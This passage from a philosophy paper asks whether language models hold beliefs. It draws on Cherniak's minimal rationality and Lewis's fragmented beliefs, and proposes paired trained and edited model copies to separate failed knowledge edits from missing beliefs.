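The other way to resist the argument is to point out how many consequences people miss. Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a believer must draw some of the inferences that would be useful to it, but not all of them. Nobody could draw them all. Checking 100 independent claims for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would mean examining 2¹⁰⁰ cases, more than 10³⁰.

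People also miss much easier inferences. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand is burning, but holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. We would say that he had both beliefs but failed to combine them. Hase and colleagues add that it can be rational to be less than fully consistent, since working through every implication of each surprising observation would leave no time for anything else.

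On Cherniak's account, a believer need not draw every obvious consequence of its beliefs, but it must draw some. Cherniak does not say how many are enough, and there is probably no such number. Which inferences are easy for the believer matters more. A transformer that has to answer at once can do only as many steps as its layers allow, and may reach the second fact too late. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained usually succeeded when they could write out the steps, so judging them only by their immediate answers would underestimate what they can infer.

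The edited models in MQuAKE do worse by this standard, since they usually failed even when they wrote out their reasoning. But GPT-J also failed more often than not before it was edited, so it was already a poor reasoner.

People can also hold beliefs that contradict one another. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He proposed that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all came into play at once. Another philosopher, Robert Stalnaker, similarly held that reasoning can consist in combining information from separate bodies of belief.

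Some results from language models look like fragmentation. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. A model that places the Space Needle in Paris when asked for its city, but in the United States when asked for its country, might likewise have one fragment for each kind of question.

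If every question can have its own fragment, though, nothing could count as evidence against belief. Even a table that listed one answer for each question would count as having beliefs, divided into very many fragments. To avoid this, we have to require that a fragment support some inferences of its own. Lewis could presumably have used his belief about the street to work out which way to walk, and the model with the false law of gravity could use that law in calculations. An edited model that can only repeat "Paris" when the question is reworded does not meet this requirement for believing that the tower is in Paris.

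People also tend to repair contradictions once they notice them, as Lewis did. A language model may correct itself during a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the contradiction will still be there in the next conversation. This is probably a difference in learning more than in belief. Someone with severe amnesia can't retain corrections either, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

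Fragmentation gives localists little help, even though it explains how a believer can miss consequences. For Lewis and Stalnaker, a fragment is a whole body of beliefs that guides many actions, and neither thought a believer must store a separate sentence for each belief. Propositional modularity requires single beliefs to be separable within a fragment. A model could therefore be fragmented and miss many consequences without having discrete beliefs.

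### Telling a bad edit from a missing belief

To test whether a failure comes from the edit or the model, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on almost the same text. Both texts would describe an invented tower, including its height and architect, but one would place it in Seattle and the other in Paris. Neither would state the tower's country. Both would describe other towers in ways that combine such facts, because the models that Karmim and colleagues trained could not combine facts without training on examples. The experimenter would then edit the Seattle copy to place the tower in Paris, and ask both copies which country it is in. For comparison, an unedited Seattle copy would answer the same question with the new location in its prompt.

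| Learned "Paris" in training | Edited to "Paris" | "Paris" in the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "France" | Fails | Answers "France" | The edit is at fault |
| Fails | Fails | Answers "France" | The model cannot use the stored fact in this inference |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model cannot make the inference at all |

Only the second pattern would suggest that the model lacks a belief about where the tower is, and even then the experimenter would also need to test the model by letting it write before it answers. If it writes that the tower is in Paris and then answers "France", it had the fact but needed to write it out before using it. If it produces the fact only when the prompt closely resembles the original sentences, it has stored something much more like an association between words. The experimenter would have to repeat these tests with many facts and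 many consequences, because a single right answer could be a guess.

The same pair of models could test discreteness. If the edited copy gave the same height and architect as before, and otherwise answered like the copy that had learned "Paris" in training, the edit would have changed only one fact and its consequences. Ramsey and colleagues could not draw a similar conclusion from Networks A and B because they could not tell which differences came from the added proposition and which from training the networks separately. Training several copies on identical text would show how much answers vary from separate training alone.

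Existing experiments cover parts of this design. In Llama 3.3 70B, training on documents and putting the fact in the prompt both led to many of the right consequences, while AlphaEdit did not. This is close to the first pattern, though the documents may have stated some of the consequences. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people. When the model had to answer at once, it could combine facts from a prompt but not from its weights, which is closer to the second pattern. When it could write out its reasoning first, it usually got the answer right.
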